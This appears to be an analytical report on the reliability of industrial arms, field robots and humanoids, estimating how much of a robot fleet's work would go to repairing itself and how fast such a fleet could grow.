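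More recent work tries to predict reliability from old fault records. Bai, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Fault data screening and failure rate prediction framework-based bathtub curve on industrial robots*, divided an existing robot into subsystems and fitted a bathtub curve to its failures. They used the curve to find where the early failures ended, then screened the fault data and fitted it again. Next they scored the factors that might make a new robot better or worse, using ranges where they were unsure, and used the scores to correct the old failure rate. They predicted a higher mean time between failures (MTBF) for the new robot than for the old one, but this forecast depends on the scores, and field data would have to confirm it. An MTBF that leaves out early failures will also overstate reliability for anyone starting up a new fleet.

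The next table converts the MTBF figures into failures per year for 1,000 arms running continuously. It does not account for time lost to repairs.

| Source of the figure | MTBF (hours) | Failures a year per 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Unimates | 500 | 17,520 |
| Canadian users, most common range | 500–1,000 | 8,760–17,520 |
| Next generation after the Unimates | 8,000 | 1,095 |
| Toyota | 30,000 | 292 |
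| Makers' usual claims | 40,000–100,000 | 88–219 |
| KUKA's claim | 400,000 | 22 |

Robot arms have clearly improved since the 1970s. But the gap between Toyota's figure and the makers' claims could be due to better robots, younger robots or a narrower definition of failure, and we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

### When the robot works but the cell has stopped

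A factory arm usually works in a cell with conveyors, clamps, sensors, safety barriers and a tool such as a welding gun. If any of these fails, the arm stops even though nothing is wrong with it. Researchers have long known that these stoppages need to be counted separately from the arm's own failures. Jones (1986), in *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, recorded stoppages in four factories and separated robot-related ones from the rest.

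Sickler gives the most widely repeated figures on why robot cells stop. He reports that the average cell works 88 percent of the time and runs for an average of 87 minutes before stopping. The robot causes about 20 percent of the stoppages. Of those, a quarter come from broken hardware such as a gear or bearing, 45 percent from position errors, for example after a collision, and the rest from other faults, such as program or sensor faults. He adds that staff fix three quarters of the problems outside the robot within 12 minutes.

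Sickler attributes these numbers to research in the International Journal of Performability Engineering covering more than 400 factories. Formic repeats several of them and names the same journal. Neither gives a title, author or year, so we know only that the survey came before Sickler's June 2019 article. We also can't check what the factories counted as a failure. Sickler was president of Tend.ai, which sold software for monitoring robot cells, and frequent stoppages gave factories a reason to buy it.

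Sickler's arithmetic is also loose. One fifth of 12 percent is 2.4 percent of the time, and a quarter of that is 0.6 percent, but he rounds these up to 2.5 percent and "almost 1%". It is unclear whether his percentages are shares of stoppages or of lost time, which makes a big difference.

If they are shares of stoppages, one stop in twenty would be due to broken robot hardware, so a gear, bearing or similar part would break every 29 hours of work. That is hard to believe, and it doesn't fit Sickler's other numbers. A cell that works 88 percent of the time and stops every 87 minutes has an average stop of about 12 minutes. Sickler writes that the rarer, longer repairs take from one to almost three hours. If one stop in twenty took two hours, those stops would account for half of all downtime, or about 6 percent of total time instead of 0.6 percent.

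The percentages make more sense as shares of lost time. Even so, if hardware repairs take two hours each and use up 0.6 percent of the time, the hardware fails about every 330 hours. For an MTBF of 40,000 hours, each repair would have to take about 240 hours, or ten days. According to the 2020 review, a failure in a critical part can take days to fix because the manufacturer has to send someone. Long waits could explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

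A more recent study gives dates and names its method, but it covers only one cell. In *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines*, Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues (2025) analyzed three years of records (2020 to 2022) from a spot-welding cell at a supplier to a South African car maker. The cell ran two 12-hour shifts. Its control screen logged running time and fault time, and maintenance staff entered the causes by hand. The team sorted the lost time by cause, counted each type of fault, and ranked the faults by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

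Maintenance problems caused 79 percent of the downtime and quality problems 16 percent. Waiting for parts to weld caused only 3 percent. The maintenance log contains 460 faults:

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Water supply | 95 |
| Reshaping of welding tips | 80 |
| Clamps | 60 |
| Light curtains (safety sensors) | 60 |
| Robot stuck | 50 |
| Part sensors | 35 |
| Weak welds | 30 |
| Part stuck | 20 |
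| Incomplete or misplaced welds | 30 |

"Robot stuck" makes up 11 percent of the total. The log doesn't separate collisions from broken gears or motors, so failed robot hardware could account for anywhere from zero to 11 percent. Most of the faults therefore lay outside the arm, as in Sickler's account.

Alaka and colleagues also plotted the cell's MTBF month by month. Their trend lines imply an MTBF of about 9 hours in mid-2020 and a little over 30 hours in mid-2021 and mid-2022, with a decline during 2022. A cell like this stops more than a thousand times as often as an arm with an MTBF of 40,000 hours should fail. If one fault in nine involved a stuck robot, the arm would still need help about every 280 hours when the cell's MTBF was a little over 30 hours.

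The study's downtime figures are hard to reconcile. It reports the cell's availability as 70 to 72 percent, against the 97 percent required, but its breakdown of downtime by cause adds up to only about 77 hours over three years. A cell running two 12-hour shifts a day at 71 percent availability would lose that much time in eleven days. The breakdown must leave out most of the lost time or measure something different, so the fault counts are safer to use than the hours.

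Whether a fault is in the robot or elsewhere in the cell matters for a factory owner deciding which supplier to call, but it matters less for a fleet without people. A blocked water pipe stops the work just as a broken gear does, and a robot has to clear it. Many of these faults take only minutes to fix, so robots with fairly basic skills might handle a good share of them. On Sickler's figures, though, a cell running all year would need about 5,300 such interventions.

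### Data from connected fleets

Robot makers now collect data that could settle many of these questions. The Japanese maker FANUC's Zero Down Time service checks data from customers' robots for signs of trouble. The company counted more than 40,000 connected robots in July 2025. Its American branch gives a lower figure in *ZDT (Zero Down Time)*, more than 35,000 worldwide as of December 2025, and claims that the service has prevented over 2,000 unplanned breakdowns.

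That is about one prevented breakdown for every 17 robots, over an unstated average period. In an earlier announcement, FANUC America (2018) said the service, which then covered 16,000 robots, had saved 1,300 hours of interruptions since 2015. That averages about five minutes per robot. The figures would be this small if the arms rarely broke down, but also if the service missed most failures. Calculating an MTBF would require the robots' total running hours and the number of breakdowns that did happen. A prevented breakdown is also hard to verify, because the part the technician replaced might have lasted for years.

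Carmakers have similar data. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026) draws on an automotive fleet of about 5,000 robots and follows 21 of them for up to three years. Sixteen had no documented mechanical trouble and five had confirmed mechanical failures. The sample was meant to test a fault detector, which needs examples of both healthy and failing robots, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the fleet. The detector uses the difference between expected and measured torque at each of the six joints, so it can show mechanics which joint is faulty. With the same records for the whole fleet, broken down by age and workload, researchers could estimate the MTBF and when wear-out begins.

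### How much of the reliability comes from people?

All these figures depend on favorable conditions. A factory arm works indoors on a fixed base, so it doesn't fall over, and it has a steady power supply, so it doesn't carry a battery. It usually repeats a few movements, whose loads engineers can calculate in advance.

Repetition also makes faults easier to spot. *Domain Adaptation for Robot Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2018) warns that software trained to predict failures raises false alarms when the robot switches to a different task. A repair robot that changes a pump in the morning and a cable in the afternoon would cause this problem constantly.

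People also service the arms, and makers assume that they will. In 2016, FANUC America explained that its monitoring service, which had won an award from General Motors, warns both the carmaker and FANUC's service center so that parts and support can arrive before the robot stops. If nobody came to repair the robot, the warning would not prevent the failure.

This service's contribution is hard to quantify because none of these studies compares serviced arms with similar arms that people left alone. Plant Services, a trade magazine, offers some evidence that routine service does less than owners think. It reports an analysis of a six-axis robot which found that many failure modes occur at random ages and that preventive maintenance could resolve at best 3 percent of all failure modes. Maintenance may still prevent more than 3 percent of failures, since one common failure mode may cause more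 of them than dozens of rare ones. Random failures still need repair, even if greasing could not have prevented them.

Manufacturers can design robots to need less service. FANUC advertises that its CRX arms, which work alongside people, need no maintenance for eight years. The claim covers the motors, reducers, cables and grease, and is based on accelerated life tests, in which engineers wear parts out faster than normal use would. If it holds true in factories, a fleet of these arms could run for years with little planned service. The arms would still break down at random, and they aren't built for the heaviest work.

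The need for human knowledge is harder to design out. *Robot Reliability Design and Improvement Method Using Advanced TPS* (Amasaka, 2022) attributes improved robot reliability partly to better hardware from suppliers and partly to users who observed the robots on the production line over long periods. *Advanced Maintenance Technologies Help Solve Robotics Problem* (1997) describes an example of such observation at a Kentucky factory, where an operator noticed that a robot that loaded a press was swaying oddly. The robot began to stop regularly with position errors, and the staff decided to replace a reducer. When they looked for the root cause, they found several other hidden problems, including signs that the robot's workload had increased.

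Even if AI systems took over this diagnostic work, the repairs would still require physical work. If 1,000 arms with an MTBF of 100,000 hours ran continuously without repair, about 645 would still be working after five years. With Toyota's 30,000 hours, only about 230 would be. Both estimates are optimistic because they exclude wear, which would set in sooner without fresh oil and grease. The cells around the arms would stop much earlier. The welding cell that Alaka and colleagues studied would probably stop within a day or two at the fault rates they recorded.

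## How reliable are the mobile and humanoid robots that would do the repairs?

The best-known records of mobile robots in the field are about twenty years old, and they show a failure every 6 to 24 hours on average. Humanoids now work in factories and warehouses, but their makers rarely publish how often the robots break, though they do publish running hours and numbers of parts moved. According to the *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker* (2026) from New Market Pitch, a market-research company, no humanoid maker has disclosed a mean time between failures (MTBF).

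### Why a fixed arm isn't enough

A factory arm can repair only what it can reach. When a welding cell stops, the fault may be a blocked water pipe behind the machine, a jammed clamp or a dirty sensor. General repair work needs a robot that can get to the fault and handle parts of many shapes.

Repair robots would work mostly in places built for people. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on humanoids in car factories, explains that conventional robots work best when engineers design the whole line around them. Rebuilding an existing factory that way often costs more than the robots do. A power plant designed for human technicians would present the same problem, and robots there would also have to get through narrow gaps and use stairs.

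Legs and hands give a robot more ways to fail. A fall can send a damaging shock through several gearboxes at once. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot trained in simulation can perform a practised movement superbly but then fall when it meets an unexpected kerb.

Weight constrains the design of mobile robots. The designer of a factory arm can choose gears much stronger than the job requires because the floor carries their weight. A mobile robot has to carry its own gears, so its designer has a reason to pick smaller ones and run them closer to their limits. By the bearing formula, doubling the load on a ball bearing cuts its life to an eighth. A bigger battery lets the robot work longer, but the added weight drains it faster and puts more load on the legs.

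Repair work also varies from hour to hour, which makes wear hard to predict. *Building Durable and Reliable Robotics in a Changing World*, a white paper from HBK, which sells reliability software, points out that modern robots rarely have uniform or predictable workloads. It adds that mechanical wear, electronic stress and control software can affect one another, so a fault in one part may spread to others.

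A single MTBF can therefore be misleading for a robot that works in several settings. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extends mean time to failure to account for operating conditions. Suppose a robot has an MTBF of 1,000 hours on flat floors and 50 hours on stairs, and spends a tenth of its time on stairs. In 1,000 hours it would fail an average of 0.9 times on the floors and twice on the stairs, for an overall MTBF of about 345 hours. A test on flat floors alone would overstate its reliability nearly threefold.

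### How failures add up across many joints

Suppose a humanoid has 30 actuators, each with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 30,000 hours. If they fail independently and any one failure stops the robot, its MTBF is 30,000 ÷ 30, or 1,000 hours. The robot would have a 99 percent chance of finishing a ten-hour shift without a joint failure, but only about a 49 percent chance of running continuously for 30 days without one.

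The figure of 30,000 hours per joint is illustrative, and factory arms suggest that a joint can run longer between failures. Toyota's arms averaged about 30,000 hours between failures for the whole arm. If such an arm has six joints, and joint failures caused every breakdown, each joint averaged about 180,000 hours. The table applies both per-joint figures to machines with different numbers of actuators, using round counts for typical designs.

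| Machine | Actuators | MTBF at 30,000 hours per actuator | MTBF at 180,000 hours per actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | 6 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Four-legged robot without an arm | 12 | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| Wheeled robot with two arms | 18 | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| Humanoid with no finger motors | 30 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Humanoid with ten motors in each hand | 50 | 600 | 3,600 |

These figures leave out batteries, computers, cameras and cables, and including them would lower every figure. But some joint failures wouldn't stop the robot. A humanoid with a failed neck joint could keep working, and one with a broken left arm could still carry a lamp. If a third of joint failures didn't stop the first humanoid, it would stop every 1,500 hours instead of every 1,000, although the fleet would have just as many joints to repair.

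Failures aren't always independent. If a fall breaks three joints, the robot stops once instead of three times, but the repair is bigger. A worn joint can also put extra load on its neighbours and cause them to fail.

### Rescue and military robots

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida collected some of the few public failure records for mobile robots. Their 2003 paper, *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, covered 13 robots of seven models over two years. The mean time between failures (MTBF) averaged 8 hours, and the robots were available less than half the time. By the availability formula, the average failure must have put a robot out of service for more than 8 hours.

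The reliability figures improved with more data. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) covered 15 robots over three years and found a mean time between failures of 24 hours. But the robots were still available only 54 percent of the time, which implies about 20 hours out of service per failure. Carlson and her colleagues warned that the times between failures and the repair times varied too widely for these averages to predict future failures reliably.

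*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), a wider review, reported similar reliability across ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles in search and rescue or military work. One study came from the World Trade Center rescue effort, and eight were field tests at Fort Leonard Wood, an American army base. The mean time between failures (MTBF) ranged from 6 to 20 hours. In one study, 35 failures occurred in 32 days.

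*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) explains that part of that range comes from differences in what counted as a failure. Its classification includes faults within the robot and human failures, such as an operator's slip. It also records whether a failure ended the task and whether people could repair it on the spot. In two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. In another, 94 percent of failures halted the task until somebody repaired the robot.

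The main source of failures differed between studies. In the 2003 study, the platform (the robot's body and running gear) caused 42 percent of the field robots' failures and the control system caused 29 percent. In the 2004 follow-up, the control system caused the most failures, at 32 percent. The 2005 review includes one study in which effectors, the parts that physically act on the surroundings, caused half the failures, and another in which the control system caused 54 percent.

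Some of these problems might not affect an AI-controlled robot. The review lists short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video among the common causes, but these matter most when a person steers the robot remotely. A robot with onboard control could keep working if it lost its connection. It would still have a body designed for a narrow range of conditions, which the review also lists as a common cause.

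More recent deep-sea records show that a robot's measured reliability depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analyzed reports from 445 deployments of Sentry, an underwater survey robot, covering about 5,400 hours. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure, including bad weather and planning mistakes. By that measure, 192 deployments had at least one failure, or one affected deployment for every 28 hours of work. Only 24 deployments ended early, or one for every 225 hours, so Sentry looks eight times more reliable if only aborted missions count.

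Two language models sorted the Sentry reports, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed. Hardware faults were the most common type, but not a majority. Sentry returns to a ship after each dive, which usually lasts 12 to 24 hours, so people can correct faults before the next dive.

Four-legged inspection robots and wheeled delivery robots are closer to what a repair fleet might use for simple rounds. Both have fewer joints than a humanoid, so they come out more reliable in the series calculation. But their running hours mainly test legs, wheels and batteries, since much of their work is carrying a camera or a parcel along a route. A robot that runs without a breakdown may also still need human help. The Hindustan Times article reports that some companies use remote workers to oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles.

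### Humanoids at work in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed account of a humanoid in factory work comes from its maker, Figure. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an eleven-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 robots placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Figure claims more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts loaded. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks of weekday work.

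Figure set three targets: a full cycle in 84 seconds, all three parts correctly placed in more than 99 percent of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. Assembly Magazine noted that the company did not share data on how well the robots met these targets. The published totals allow a rough check of the cycle time. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or an average of one every 150 seconds of running time. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, or they may have been slow or stopped.

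Figure also reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, and it names the forearm as the most frequent point of hardware failure, so the record was not perfect. Even 1,250 hours without a failure would be decent evidence only for an MTBF above about 420 hours, not for one in the thousands. A robot with a constant failure rate and an MTBF of about 420 hours has a 5 percent chance of running that long without a failure.

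In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, a manager at BMW's Spartanburg plant describes the pilot as a success and looks forward to using the next model, Figure 03, to put parts in order for assembly. But the task was much narrower than repair work. Centrum.cz reports that the robot did one job in a prepared and supervised area, while people dealt with anything unusual.

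Agility Robotics claims far more running time for its humanoid, Digit, which it says has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). That would be enough for a useful MTBF. If Digit's joints failed at the rate in the 30-actuator example, they would have failed about 65 times. Crowe's article gives no failure count, so the MTBF can't be calculated from it.

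The company's other milestone is just as hard to interpret. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. It doesn't state how many hours or robots this took, or how often people had to step in. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker* (2026) dates the start of the count to June 2024. The average would then be fewer than 300 boxes per working day, so the total is better evidence of Digit's endurance than of its speed.

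Even 65,000 hours may reveal little about wear, because they are spread over many robots. The tracker estimates that about 75 Digits are in use, and plausibly anywhere from 40 to 150. If those robots did all the work, each has run for about 870 hours on average, or 430 to 1,600 hours across that range. Agility's financial plan assumes the next version will last five years. In that time, a robot would run for about 10,400 hours if it worked one eight-hour shift each weekday, or 36,500 hours if it worked 20 hours every day, which GeekWire gives as Digit's daily maximum. A few Digits may have run much longer than average, since one factory has used the robot in daily eight-hour shifts since early 2025, but most would still have had little use.

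Less data is available on other well-known humanoids. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure that the Walker S2, made by the Chinese company UBTech, reached 30 to 50 percent of human productivity on selected tasks. At that pace, a repair that takes a person one hour would take the robot about 2 to 3.3 hours. The robot would also wear more per job, unless its slower movements put less load on its joints.

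Tesla has published no comparable record for Optimus. A table by the website Live in the Future lists no verified hours of useful work and no commercial customers for the robot. Demonstrations can't replace such a record. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* notes that they show peak performance rather than repeatability, and that people have sometimes been helping robots that appeared to work alone. Most new humanoids aren't doing industrial work. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in the Hindustan Times article, over 60 percent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to research, entertainment or the gathering of data.

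### When the robot works but the task fails

A robot can fail at its job without breaking down. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) relays a newsletter's account of a trial in which the Chinese company AgiBot put six humanoids to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. Four finished the shift. One couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and another couldn't stock the shelves. Neither was reported to have broken down.

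In the same week, two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts through an eight-hour factory shift with no reported malfunctions. That is encouraging, but it adds up to only 16 robot-hours, and Xiaomi didn't disclose how many parts the robots sorted.

Xiaomi has been more open about success rates. The Polish article *Robot awansował z praktykanta* (CHIP, 2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that a humanoid placing nuts on a car production line improved from 90.2 percent success in March to 98 percent in July. People succeed about 99 percent of the time. If the robot still has 76 seconds for each cycle, it would fail nearly eight times in an eight-hour shift of about 379 cycles, compared with about four times for a person. On two newer tasks, it succeeded 90 percent of the time. CHIP cautions that Xiaomi hasn't explained how it counted attempts, how often people intervened or how often the robot needed service.

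These percentages matter for repair work because a single job has many steps. Suppose replacing a motor takes 30 steps and an error in any step spoils the job. A robot that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would complete only 55 percent of jobs. At 99 percent it would complete 74 percent, and at 90 percent only 4 percent. In practice, a robot could notice many mistakes and try again, but some, such as dropping a screw into an open gearbox or stripping a thread, would require a second repair.

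### Hands and forearms

The forearm that gave Figure trouble at BMW has to hold three joints, their electronics and their wiring in a tight space that is hard to cool. In Figure 02, a small circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist actuators. Figure removed this board and the moving cables in its next model and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

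Moving cables are a problem for other makers too. Reflex, whose robot has two arms on a wheeled base, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times article. A wire that bends once every two seconds would reach 20 million bends in about 11,100 hours, or fifteen months of continuous work. A robot has many such wires, and some could break earlier.

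Neither Figure nor Agility gives a working life for its robots' hands in these announcements. Running hours would be a poor measure of it, because wear depends on how often and how hard a hand grips. Suppose the cords in a finger last a million grips. If a robot gripped one part at a time at the BMW robots' average rate of 72 an hour, the cords would last about 13,900 hours. If it gripped a tool or a screw every six seconds during repairs, they would last about 1,700 hours, or ten weeks of continuous work.

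GeekWire reports that Agility plans to give the next version of Digit swappable hands. This should shorten repairs and would let one robot use different hands for different jobs. Simple pincers are cheaper than fingers and have fewer parts to break, so a robot could save its delicate hands for connectors and small screws. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says in the Hindustan Times article that the best robot hands can be extremely dexterous but cannot match the sensitivity of human hands. This makes it harder to do work such as fitting a strain-wave gear.

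### How much of the gap can engineering close?

Humanoids are less reliable than factory arms partly because the technology is immature. The faulty forearm at BMW had a specific cause that Figure could remove by redesign, though the company has not yet published results showing whether the new wrist lasts longer. Better software and testing can also reduce the control system instability that Carlson and Murphy found in many field robots. Factory arms improved in a similar way after the early Unimates.

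But the demands of the work account for some of it too. In the table above, the humanoid without finger motors has an MTBF of 1,000 hours, a thirtieth of the factory arm's 30,000. Joints as good as the arm's would raise this to 6,000 hours. The remaining fivefold difference comes entirely from the humanoid having 30 joints instead of six. To match the arm, the humanoid would need joints with an MTBF of 900,000 hours each.

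Even 6,000 hours may be optimistic, because the humanoid's joints would have to match the arm's reliability while weighing less and surviving falls. Better balance would reduce falls, and stronger materials would allow lighter joints. But a lighter gear under the same load will generally wear out sooner, and designers can't remove that trade-off entirely.

Using robots on wheels instead of humanoids would avoid some of this. A wheeled robot doesn't have to balance, and it can carry a heavier battery and stronger gears. By the same calculation, one with 18 actuators as reliable as the arm's would have an MTBF of 10,000 hours. It would need ramps or lifts instead of stairs, and enough room to reach every machine. A new data center could easily provide these, but an old power plant might not, so a fleet that maintained both would probably still need some robots with legs.

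## How much of its work and growth would a fleet lose to its own upkeep?

When robots repair one another, every breakdown uses up some of the fleet's labor. For factory arms, the loss would be tiny. For humanoids that fail once a week, it might be 6 to 30 percent of all working hours, depending on how quickly robots can do the repairs. Robots as fragile as the rescue and military machines of twenty years ago could keep up with their own breakdowns only if they worked more than half as fast as human technicians. A fleet also has to replace robots that are beyond repair, which slows its growth.

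### Calculating the upkeep share

The upkeep share is the fraction of a fleet's working hours that goes into maintaining the fleet itself. Repairs and scheduled service both add to it:

upkeep share = (labor hours per repair ÷ MTBF) + (labor hours per service ÷ hours between services)

Suppose a fleet works 100,000 hours in total and each robot fails once every 1,000 hours on average. The fleet will have about 100 failures, and if each takes 20 hours of labor to repair, repairs use 2,000 hours, or 2 percent of the total. If each robot also gets a two-hour service every 200 hours, service takes another 1 percent, bringing upkeep to 3 percent.

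Labor hours don't include waiting, unlike the repair time in the availability formula. A robot that waits three days for a part and then needs two hours of work is out of service for 74 hours but uses only two hours of the fleet's labor. If the work needs two robots, one to hold up the broken arm and one to undo the bolts, it takes four hours of labor. Travel, diagnosis, recalibration and the test run also count as labor.

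The repairing robots also wear out as they work. At an upkeep share of u, one hour of useful work creates u hours of upkeep, those hours create u² hours of further upkeep, and so on. The total number of working hours for each useful hour is:

1 + u + u² + u³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − u)

If upkeep requires 3 percent of a fleet's working hours, each useful hour takes 1.03 working hours. At 50 percent it takes two, and at 90 percent it takes ten. At 100 percent, the fleet can maintain itself but has no time for anything else. Above 100 percent, broken robots pile up even if the working ones do nothing but repairs, and without outside help the fleet eventually stops.

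Charging reduces a robot's working hours but doesn't change its upkeep share, because charging at a dock uses no robot labor. A robot that spends an hour at a dock for every four hours of work has about 7,000 working hours a year instead of 8,760.

### Factory arms, humanoids and field robots

The table applies the formula to a factory arm with reliability at the low end of makers' claims, a humanoid that fails once a week, and a field robot as unreliable as those in Carlson and Murphy's 2003 study. The repair times and the humanoid's failure rate are illustrative.

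| Robot | MTBF (hours) | Labor per repair (hours) | Upkeep share | Working hours per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | 40,000 | 8 | 0.02% | 1.0002 |
| Humanoid | 168 | 10 | 6% | 1.06 |
| Early field robot | 8 | 4 | 50% | 2 |

These shares leave out scheduled service, which could easily take more time than repairs for the factory arm. If someone checks the arm for 15 minutes every 150 hours and services it for eight hours every 6,000 hours, the share rises to about 0.3 percent, sixteen times the figure for repairs alone. That is still very little, but the equipment around the arm would need far more work. On Sickler's figures for factory cells, a helper would spend about 14 percent of the running time clearing stoppages.

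### What happens if robots are slower than technicians?

A trained technician with the right tools might need eight hours for a factory arm or ten for a humanoid. Robots would probably take longer at first. UBTech's Walker S2 reportedly reached at most half of human productivity on selected tasks, and repairs are less repetitive than most factory jobs. In the next table, every repair takes a robot five times as long as it takes a technician.

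| Robot | Share at technician speed | Share at a fifth of that speed | Slowdown that brings the share to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5,000 times |
| Humanoid | 6% | 30% | 17 times |
| Early field robot | 50% | 250% | 2 times |

Upkeep would barely reduce the useful work the arms do. A fleet of 100 humanoids would do the useful work of 70, which is a large loss but sustainable. The field robots would create two and a half hours of repair work for every hour they worked, so they couldn't maintain themselves.

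Failed repairs raise the share of work spent on upkeep further. A robot that completes only 55 percent of its repair jobs, as in the earlier motor-replacement example, needs an average of 1.8 attempts per repair, even if failed attempts do no damage. If each attempt takes 50 hours, the humanoids' upkeep share would rise from 30 to 54 percent, and they would have to work 2.2 hours for each useful hour. Because the effects of slow repairs and failed repairs multiply, the two together could take up too much of a fleet's time even if neither looked serious enough to do so by itself.

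A fleet can avoid much of this by using different robots for repairs. Suppose fixed arms in a workshop repair the field robots, at 2.5 hours of arm work for every hour a field robot works. The arms need only 0.001 hours of repair per hour of work, so maintaining them adds very little. Each useful hour in the field would take about 3.5 robot-hours in total, which is a lot but possible. A share above 100 percent rules out self-maintenance only when the robots doing the repairs are as fragile as the ones they repair. The workshop would still need something to carry broken robots in from the field and to repair the arms when they fail.

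### Queues for repair

The upkeep share is an average, but breakdowns don't arrive evenly. Suppose a workshop has one repair bench, each repair takes ten hours on average, and each humanoid fails about once every 1,000 working hours. Repairs for 100 working humanoids would take up all of the bench's time, so it would fall behind whenever several robots broke down on the same day and have no idle time to catch up.

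Queueing theory gives a simple formula for this case, if breakdowns come at random and repair times vary widely:

average time out of service = average repair time ÷ (1 − share of time the bench is busy)

| Humanoids working | Bench busy | Average time out of service | Humanoids broken at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 20 hours | 1 |
| 80 | 80% | 50 hours | 4 |
| 90 | 90% | 100 hours | 9 |
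| 95 | 95% | 200 hours | 19 |

To keep 95 humanoids working instead of 80, the fleet would need 114 robots instead of 84. Building a second bench would be better. More regular repair times would also shorten the queue. This is another reason to prefer module swaps, since replacing a whole arm takes about the same time whatever has broken inside it.

Larger fleets can share their repair benches. If two benches are each busy 90 percent of the time and each has its own queue, a broken humanoid is out of service for 100 hours on average. A single shared queue cuts this to about 53 hours, because neither bench is idle while robots wait for the other. A fleet of general-purpose robots could also move robots from production to repair whenever the queue grew, though this would interrupt their other work.

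### Why small fleets are more exposed to chance

Suppose each robot works 90 percent of the time and a site needs at least three quarters of its robots working. A site with four robots would fall short about 5 percent of the time, or 460 hours a year, while a site with forty would fall short only about 0.15 percent of the time, or 13 hours a year. The smaller site falls short more often because two robots of four are more likely to be down at once by chance than eleven of forty.

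People can restart a site whose robots have all broken down, but without people the breakdown is permanent unless robots come from somewhere else. The table shows the average time until every robot in a small fleet is broken at once, if each robot fails every 168 hours on average and each working robot can repair one broken robot at a time.

| Robots in the fleet | Ten-hour repairs | Fifty-hour repairs |
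|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 days | 22 days |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 months |
| 8 | Over 40,000 years | 4 years |

With ten-hour repairs, eight robots are enough to make it extremely unlikely that the whole fleet will be broken at once by chance. A faulty software update, a shortage of parts or some other problem would stop them long before 40,000 years were up. With fifty-hour repairs, even eight robots would last only a few years, because others often fail before a repair is finished.

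A repair robot can also break down partway through a job. Stancliff and colleagues, who call mobile robots "notoriously unreliable" in a Carnegie Mellon report, show how designers can use failure rates to predict a robot's chance of completing its mission, and then weigh reliability against cost. The same approach works for repairs. A humanoid that fails every 168 hours on average has a 94 percent chance of finishing a ten-hour repair without a breakdown, but only a 74 percent chance of finishing a fifty-hour one. The early field robot would have an 8 percent chance of finishing a twenty-hour repair.

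Doubling the humanoid's mean time between failures would raise its chance of finishing the fifty-hour repair from 74 to 86 percent. Keeping a second humanoid on standby to take over if the first fails would raise the chance to 96 percent. The standby robot is the better choice for this job if it costs less than the improvement in reliability, but it helps only if it can continue the half-finished work.

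Spare parts follow the same pattern. Suppose a small fleet averages four failures of one wrist module between deliveries. It needs eight spares, twice the average, to be about 98 percent sure of having enough. A fleet a hundred times larger would average 400 failures and need about 440 spares for the same confidence, only 10 percent more than the average. Several small sites could get some of this benefit by sharing a store, if robots or vehicles could carry parts between them.

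### Growth after replacing worn-out robots

At some point a robot costs more to repair than to replace. A growing fleet then has to build two kinds of robot, those that add to the fleet and those that replace worn-out members:

net growth = gross growth − replacement rate

A fleet that would double in a year if its robots never wore out builds about 0.69 new robots per existing robot a year (the natural logarithm of 2, assuming continuous growth). If robots last five years on average, a fifth of the fleet needs replacing each year. Net growth is then 0.49 robots per existing robot a year, and the fleet takes about 1.4 years to double (0.69 ÷ 0.49).

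This calculation assumes constant replacement, with the same fraction of the fleet wearing out each year however old the robots are. Real robots wear out with age, and in a growing fleet most of them are young. If a fleet doubles every year and hasn't yet retired any robots, half of them are less than a year old and about 3 percent are more than five years old. The table gives the doubling time under constant replacement and under the opposite extreme, where every robot lasts exactly the same time.

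| Robot life | Constant replacement | Every robot lasts exactly this long |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 years | 1.04 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 year | Shrinks by half every 2.3 years | Shrinks by half every year |

A real fleet would probably fall between the two columns, closer to the left if accidents destroy many robots and closer to the right if most wear out. A life of five or ten years makes little difference in either case. The break-even life is about 1.4 years in both columns, because a robot that produces 0.69 new robots a year takes that long to replace itself.

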